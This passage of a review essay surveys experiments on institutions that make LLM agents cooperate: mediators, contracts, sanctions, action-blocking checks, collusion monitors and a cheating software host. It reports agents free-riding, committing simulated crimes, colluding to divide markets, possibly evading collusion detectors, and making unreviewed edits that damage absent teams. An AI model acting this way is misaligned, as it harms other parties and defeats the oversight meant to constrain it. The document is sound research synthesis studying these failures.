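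The other two arrangements work even if the players never meet again. In the quota game, suppose a mediator announces that it will restrain both boats if both delegate their choice to it, and will overuse on a boat's behalf if only that boat delegates. A boat whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by overusing, and 0 by restraining itself. If the partner doesn't delegate, the boat gets the same by delegating as by overusing, so it never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself.

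The boats might agree to a contract under which a boat that overuses pays the other 2.5. A boat that overuses while its partner shows restraint then gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get from restraint. A boat that restrains itself while its partner overuses also gets 2.5, which is more than the 1 it would get by overusing too. The payment works like a fine, except that the victim receives it.

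In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation, and all four also leave mutual defection as an equilibrium. In practice they differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 the payoff when everybody cooperates:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not calculated |
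| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how competition affects cooperative agents. When there is no arrangement, competition eliminates them, as it did among the obedient boats that met in random pairs. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate earn more, so competition favours them.

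Reputation did poorly partly because the models handled it oddly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Contracts can shift the gains to one side, a drawback that the average hides. Under contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have yielded, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

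The games were very simple, with two or three players and at most four actions each. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* describes a more complicated test. Each of 18 agents, all built on DeepSeek-V3, produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent offered a swap could accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Programs that always cheated joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, until there were 16 of them. The table gives the honest agents' average earnings:

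| Arrangement | First 50 rounds (no cheating programs) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes both sides of a swap | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
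| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay to impose | 189 | 685 |

The researchers conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. When both traders used the mediator, neither could keep the other's goods without delivering its own. To punish a cheat, a victim had to spend 1 to make the cheat lose 3, and it could instead leave the punishment to others.

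However, the researchers ran each arrangement only once, so chance may explain the smaller gaps. Some of the large ones are also puzzling. Traders with a court earned a third less than traders without one, even before the cheating programs arrived. Yet the researchers say that agents rarely used the court because of its fees, and a rarely used court should have left earnings about the same.

A test of the mediator against saboteurs built on DeepSeek-V3 also suggests caution. The most effective saboteurs cited real trades and invented suspicious motives for them, and honest agents earned 13% less than they had with the simple cheating programs. But the crudest saboteurs raised honest earnings by 14%. The researchers think these saboteurs served as extra trading partners, but with single runs, differences of this size could also be noise. So could the mediator's 15% lead over free choice of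 partners, though its lead over sanctions is too large to dismiss as noise.

Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than messages alone in the marketplace, probably because they took more work to use there. In *CoopEval*, the players voted on one contract and then played a single game under it. In the marketplace, traders had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They also broke about a fifth of the contracts that fell due, despite the penalty. North's point about transaction costs applies here, since a contract can be more of a burden to arrange than the cheating it prevents.

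### Choosing to live under sanctions

Sanctions may work better among agents that choose to be subject to them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment in which people could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round they chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the group's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, each gets back about 0.23 of a token for every token it contributes, so an agent does better to contribute nothing. But if all seven contribute all 20 tokens, each gets back 32. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend tokens to give another member 1 token or take away 3.

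| Model | Type | Rounds spent in the sanctioning group | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Standard | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 98.5% | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Standard | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 100.0% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 47.6% | 9.2 |
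| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 28.0% | 5.4 |

Models trained to reason at length before answering often avoided the sanctioning group and contributed less. Agents built on o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, and some wrote that free-riding was the best strategy where nobody could punish them. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group but contributed only about half its tokens.

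Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, so the standard models did not cooperate by deterring each other. DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every 20 rewards, which may help explain why it did so badly in the marketplace, where punishment was the only sanction available.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times but o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once. Their prompts also didn't tell the agents what goal to pursue, so the models may have assumed different goals. Later results make it doubtful that reasoning itself undermines cooperation. In *CoopEval*, recent models without extended reasoning also defected in one-shot dilemmas, and in Rehm's poorest fishery, extended reasoning helped communities survive.

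### Refusing an act or punishing it

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared the two kinds of enforcement directly in *Guardrails Between Agents*, using four studies with 79 runs. Ten agents, all built on the same Grok model, live in a simulated town for two or three days of game time. They can work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers rebuilt the town from material published about Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which all ten Grok agents died within four days.

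To prevent crime, a program checked every action and refused the four crimes before they took effect, which is a form of regimentation. In the first two studies, no crime occurred in any of the eight runs with this check. The researchers counted only crimes that the software carried out, so a working check almost guaranteed this result. The 124 refused attempts are more informative because they show that agents kept trying, though one agent, called Anchor, made 109 of them. In a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run turned to punching once they had used up their intimidations, so a ban has to cover substitutes too.

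To deter crime, the software penalised offenders if a victim or witness reported the crime and the software could prove the report. The second study recorded 267 crimes under this system, compared with 191 when nothing enforced the rules. In that study, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The software proved 21 of 50 reports when it relied on witnesses, and 36 of 39 when it had a signed record of every action. Total crimes were also lower with the signed record, at 118 instead of 154.

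Offenders committed their next crime a median of one game hour after a penalty, usually on their next turn, since agents acted once an hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence could not replace prevention in this world.

This is weak evidence that sanctions can't deter language models in general. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties, and its character description included an instruction to create conflict. The penalties were also too small to deter crime. By the study's estimate, an offender gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report succeeded. The offender could therefore still expect to gain, as an agent that overuses the resource can in the quota game when the expected fine is below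 the gain. A penalty of more than about 240 points would have been a fairer test.

The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it. They may have responded to the greater certainty of punishment. But their instructions also included the statement that reported crimes were always proven, which alone could have reduced the number of crimes.

### Who runs the mediator

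*CoopEval* and the marketplace study both assumed an honest mediator. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them run the town's software. There were no crimes in five runs with an honest host. In five more runs, the researchers made the host cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others. The host's agents committed all 71 crimes in these runs. None of the 42 complaints succeeded, while all 55 false reports led to penalties for innocent agents.

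The alternative was a shared record without a host. Every organisation checked each action itself, and an action took effect only if all the organisations other than the actor's own accepted it, so none had the final say over its own agents. Under this arrangement, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions.

These outcomes follow from the design, and the researchers treated them as checks that the system worked. They did not know how the victims would react, but expected them to stop filing reports that had no effect, or to retaliate. Instead, complaints by the two honest organisations' agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. Nobody proposed expelling the host's agents, and the victims did not find a way to correct the institution themselves.

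The experiment also left out an obvious form of cheating, in which an organisation blocks its rivals' legitimate actions. Any organisation can do this if all the others must accept an action before it goes ahead, but the cheating organisation always treated the others' actions honestly. The agents also could not attack the protocol. Two of the three researchers designed that protocol and all three designed its system of rules, so they have a stake in the result. They registered their plans in advance, reported every run and published their data, which limits the risk of bias, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

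### Cooperation at other people's expense

When sellers collude, an institution has to break up cooperation instead of sustaining it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which two firms sell the same two products and decide how much of each to supply. Prices fall as supply rises, so both firms can keep prices high if each supplies a different product.

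The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six combinations, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. The first had no governance. In the second, the prompt included a written constitution that forbade dividing the market. In the third, an automatic monitor checked the public record for signs of collusion and applied a published scale of penalties: warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, then temporary suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

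Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, 44% with the constitution and 6% with enforcement. The constitution had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's collusion was worse on average with the constitution than without it. In Abdullah X's experiment, by contrast, agents never broke an unenforced written rule. That rule prohibited a single recognisable act, sending a restricted file to the wrong agent. Dividing a market takes many separate supply decisions that each look innocent, so a model may drift into it more easily.

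Punishment after the fact worked here, under much better conditions than in the simulated town. The monitor saw every firm's output without waiting for a report, and a fine could take a whole round's profit. The agents still had to experience the penalties, as the monitor acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

The main weakness is that the monitor looked for specialisation and market concentration, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. Firms might have learned to avoid these signs while keeping prices high another way. Their profits were lower under enforcement, but fines account for part of that. The monitor also sent firms an update on their status every round, whereas the constitution never changed, so the reminders may explain some of the improvement.

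Agents can harm outsiders without gaining from it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) describes agents that worked on separate programming tasks and each owned certain files. An agent that needed a change to another agent's file was supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner often made the change as a favour, sometimes without being asked directly. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward.

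Across four models, such favours occurred in 58.8% of runs on a purpose-built benchmark and in 95% of runs on one based on realistic software projects. Some tasks in the first benchmark contained a trap, in which the obvious change would damage the work of an absent team. On these tasks, 43.7% of completed favours harmed that team, although a safe alternative always existed. The researchers deliberately set the traps and shut down the reviewer, so these rates don't measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

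File permissions could not have prevented the favours, because each owner was allowed to edit its own files. Choudhury and colleagues discuss a stricter social law under which an agent may change only the files that its current task requires. This rules out all unreviewed favours, including harmless ones. A looser law would permit help outside an agent's task once a check had shown that the help harmed nobody else. But this law would reliably prevent harm only if the check could detect every kind of damage to every absent team. Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws also had to balance preventing harm against leaving agents free to act.

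### Older models

Many of these results come from models well behind today's leading ones. Piatti and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2025. The marketplace study appeared in July 2026 but used DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. *CoopEval* and the study of collusion relied mainly on models from 2025. Rehm's eight models include some from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several small ones, such as GPT-5.4 Nano. The Grok model in the simulated town is also not among today's leading models.

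The age of the models matters most where an institution depends on agents choosing to use it. Under mediation in *CoopEval*, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Stronger models may be better at using mediators and contracts, and also at finding gaps in them. A program that blocks forbidden acts does not depend on agents choosing to use it, but it has to withstand any attempt to disable it, and stronger models would also be better at disabling it.
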